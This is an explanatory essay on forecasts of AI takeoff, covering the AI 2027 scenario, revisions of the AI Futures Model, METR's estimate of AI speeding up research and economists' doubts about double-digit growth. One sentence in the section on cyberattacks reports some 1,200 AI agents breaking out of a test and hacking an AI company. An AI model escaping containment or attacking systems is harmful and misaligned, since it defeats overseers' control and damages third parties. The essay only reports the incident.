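With Davidson's settings, the model put human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating the inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

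### AI 2027 and its successor

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario as one in which coding agents greatly speed up AI research during 2027 and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

The takeoff forecast behind the scenario started from a list of milestones, the first of which was a superhuman coder. The forecasters estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divided each estimate by how many times faster they expected AI to make research. If people would need four years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the step takes about five months.

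The companion model, which forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, implicitly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, so doubling the speed of research would permanently double the growth of software efficiency. The AI Futures Project corrected this in December 2025, in a new model covering the whole path to superintelligence. The new model also added computing power for experiments, lowered the forecasts of staff and chips, and changed other inputs. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before the superhuman coder arrives.

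The new model has four main milestones:

- **Automated Coder**: the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher**: AI can do all AI research, and human researchers are obsolete.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI**: AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence**: AI is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

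Before the first milestone, AI speeds up research mostly by writing code. After it, faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Progress then depends on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, which helps the company build AI with still better taste.

This loop accelerates only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The model's measure of this is b, the time that one doubling of AI's boost to research takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

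$$T \, \frac{1 - b^n}{1 - b}$$

The *AI 2027* forecast implied a b of about 0.7. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would then take 17 months. With the new model's median b of 1.2, they would take 45 months. But b is below 1 in 38 percent of the new model's simulations and below 0.7 in 17 percent. These values leave out growth in computing power, which the full model includes and which makes takeoff faster.

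The forecasters estimate b partly from how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median researcher does, and from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability on other skills. No company has yet published a long record of AI's research taste, so the forecasters rely on these weak substitutes for measuring it directly.

### Dating the Automated Coder

The December version forecast the date of the first milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete. But nobody knows what time horizon AI would need before a company could do without programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other methods in August, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI.

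A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is U₀ now, doubles in this sense every d months, and must reach U₁, the wait is

$$d \, \log_2 \frac{U_1 - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. These give 21 months, or about May 2028. Starting from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would move the date up to autumn 2027. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would delay it to spring 2030.

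All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because the forecasters chose the thresholds by judgement and acknowledge that they may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simplified uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

The AI Futures Project also slowed its modeled takeoff somewhat in August by simulating the training run a company needs before it can use new algorithms. It made explicit that its dates assume companies go as fast as technically feasible.

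METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model at the time. The smaller model's median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032, and most of its simulations give 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. The prediction of very rapid progress therefore doesn't depend on the larger model's details, although both models extrapolate current trends in computing power and algorithms.

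### The November 2026 revision

In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making research progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is 80 percent of a doubling on a log scale. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range.

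Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

| Date of forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in January 2027 (Lifland's median settings) |
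| December 2025 | Superhuman coder in December 2031 (Lifland's median settings) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

The April 2026 row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The rows are only roughly comparable because their milestones differ, but the dates first moved later by years and then moved earlier. Changes to the model and its inputs caused the first shift, and METR's report was the largest single cause of the latest one.

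For their newest dates, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's 1.7, which give a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. This method is weak because the model had given that observation a very low probability, so the forecast comes from a few unusual runs of a model that had just failed a test. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these use figures from Anthropic or its staff, so they are not independent of one another.

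The evidence is stronger for some acceleration than for any of these dates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. That threshold requires the pace of progress to have doubled, plausibly because of AI. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

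AI 2027, the scenario that started the series, has held up fairly well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

### One set of assumptions for another

Takeoff models explain the part of the future that most economic models take as given, and leave out much of what economists explain.

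| | Usual economic models | Davidson (2023) | AI Futures Model (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | rated once, or an assumed curve | rises with effective compute | rises with effective compute, on a single index |
| Threshold for full automation | the modeller's choice, if there is one | a guess of about 10^36 operations | extrapolated trends plus guessed end points |
| AI research | absent, or done by people | people and AI | people and AI, with coding separate from taste |
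| Difficulty of finding ideas | estimated for the whole economy | past trends in software and hardware, extrapolated | past trends in AI software, extrapolated |
| Spending on chips and staff | depends on output or saving | rises as human-level AI gets closer | a forecast fed in from outside |
| Use of AI in the economy | an assumed share, or wherever it is cheaper | judged separately from takeoff | left out |
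| Prices, wages and demand | central | play little part | left out |
| Regulation and deliberate delay | mostly left out | left to judgement | assumed away |

GATE comes closest to combining the two approaches, but it too has no wages, prices or regulation. The AI Futures Model is the furthest from combining them. Its AI capability is endogenous, but it takes spending on chips as an input, so a fall in AI companies' revenue would not slow progress in the model unless the user changed the inputs.

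Using a single index is also a strong assumption. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to the index, which then determines how good AI is at coding, research and everything else. The AI Futures Project calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough. Takeoff models can therefore give a precise-looking date for AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything, although most of their equations are about AI research.

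Takeoff models are more useful for questions about the research process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new AI model for their own research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this proposal in the newest AI Futures takeoff model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Economic models of automation that assume a fixed path for AI could not estimate these delays.

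### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion in output once capital replaces labour. But they doubt that all five of their conditions, which such models implicitly assume, will hold.

They first calculate that an economy must grow by 16.6 percent a year to grow tenfold in fifteen years. Doubling in that time takes only 4.7 percent a year, or 6.1 percent a year over the last ten years if growth stays at 2 percent for the first five. They contrast these rates with Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent a year, and with an Anthropic researcher's advice to expect the economy to double repeatedly during the 2030s.

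For a takeoff, automation must first be fast and reach the whole economy. Davidson partly agrees with those who doubt this will happen. He expected the share of cognitive tasks AI could do to rise from 20 to 100 percent in about three years, but thought it would take about ten years for the share of economic tasks AI actually did to rise from 20 to over 95 percent. Adoption would be slower, in his view, because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth, workers would try to block their replacements, and people would be cautious about handing over decisions.

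Even Davidson's slow case is very fast. If people's share of tasks falls from 80 to 5 percent in ten years, machines take over about 24 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the annual rate for American business since 1950 has been 1.7 percent. Davidson adds that companies might keep their best AI for research and then release superhuman systems all at once, and that these systems could help overcome the barriers to their own use. This is possible, but nobody has seen an industry adopt anything that way.

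Takeoff also requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Moll and Imas list three things they could spend on instead: messy jobs, services in which the human relationship matters, and scarce physical inputs. These are the weak links of the task-based models. Takeoff models have no prices, so they can't be used to show whether spending would shift this way. The best available reply is that GDP includes investment, and a shortage of human carers need not slow the construction of chip factories and robots. This addresses the first two items but not the third, because factories need land, metals and power.

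The third condition is that firms invest to produce the output and that somebody buys it. Davidson estimated that 20%-AI could readily add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP. The world was spending about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research. Spending ten times as much on both would cost $1.2 trillion a year, so investors would have an obvious reason to pay. These figures support the assumption about investment better than the one about buyers, because the $10 trillion is what AI could add if firms used it and customers could afford the results.

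Fast growth also requires that AI-driven cyberattacks not destroy a lot of economic value. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that cyber defence could keep pace with attack, since AI speeds up both. But they also describe about 1,200 OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so defence is not keeping pace everywhere. Still, a single disaster would not rule out fast growth. If an attack cost 5 percent of GDP in one year and the economy then recovered, the average growth rate over a decade would hardly change. To prevent fast growth, attacks would have to do more damage every year or make firms afraid to use AI at all.

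Takeoff modellers say the most about the final condition, explosive technological progress from automated research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If the return is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does all the research. At the estimated values, and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. However, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return at 1, and training runs, which can take three months or more, could be a bottleneck.

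METR's November report strengthens this reply. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already made research nearly twice as fast without running into a shortage of computing power. In his view, this rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has heard from economists. A 1.7-fold speed-up is close to the twofold ceiling that applies if researchers and experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Davidson still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck a little later, and he considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

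The takeoff modellers have a good answer to the fifth condition but only partial answers to the others. Moll and Imas need just one condition to fail badly, so they have the easier case to make for the next few years. But fast growth is possible without the fifth condition, since productive enough machine workers could bring it about without new technology.

Moll and Imas's public bet tests a weaker claim than the one in their essay, because the bet's threshold is growth of 15 percent a year and the essay's is 10. If American GDP per person grew by 12 percent a year from 2027 to 2033, it would end up 2.2 times as high, and Moll and Imas would win the bet even though their forecast had failed.

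### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could accelerate enormously with little effect on the economy, because the feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, such as finding ways to train a model with less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these from the broad capabilities that make AI useful in most other work.

Suppose every doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles AI's ability to find further improvements but raises its ability at ordinary work by only 7 percent. After ten doublings, AI is about 1,000 times as good at improving algorithms and twice as good at ordinary work. A takeoff model that measured only research would show explosive growth, even though GDP might grow strongly for only a few years.

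There are reasons to expect some difference of this kind. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and find out within hours whether the change helped. Chan and colleagues say that biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the real world. They add that even AI with superhuman ability in every field might not speed up technology much, since people would still have to run experiments, build supply chains and comply with regulations.

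Low productivity growth can't show which of these explanations is right, because both predict it. Tests of AI on ordinary work are better evidence. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of freelance projects that the best agent completed acceptably rose from 16 to 41 percent between mid-2026 and November. This was a large gain in work unrelated to AI research, and it happened while research at Anthropic was speeding up. For digital work, slow adoption therefore probably explains the weak economic effects so far better than narrow capabilities do. The index includes no physical work, where the distinction may matter much more.

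### Why economists and technologists disagree

The two groups disagree partly because they measure different things. A forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is compatible with a forecast of 4 or 5 percent economic growth in the early 2030s. The groups mostly disagree about the link between AI research capability and economic growth, which neither kind of model represents well.

Moll and Imas think technologists misjudge the wider economy because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Somebody who watched that happen might well expect the same in hospitals and on building sites, but software accounts for only about 2 percent of American GDP, and a hospital can't undo a bad decision as easily as a programmer can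 undo a bad edit. Moll and Imas also suggest motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth mathematics as explanations for the technologists' view.

Economists are biased by their surroundings. They estimate how easily firms replace one input with another, or how quickly ideas get harder to find, using data from decades in which machines never did most of the research. Those estimates are the best available evidence about ordinary times, but an economist who relies on them will be late to notice when conditions change. The AI Futures Project's forecasters had the opposite habit of watching every new benchmark, and November's figures surprised them too.

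The division doesn't follow professions exactly. Anton Korinek, an economist who also works at Anthropic, signed Chan and colleagues' paper alongside Davidson, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Korinek also helped build the economic model whose modest scenario adds less than one percent to productivity by 2030.
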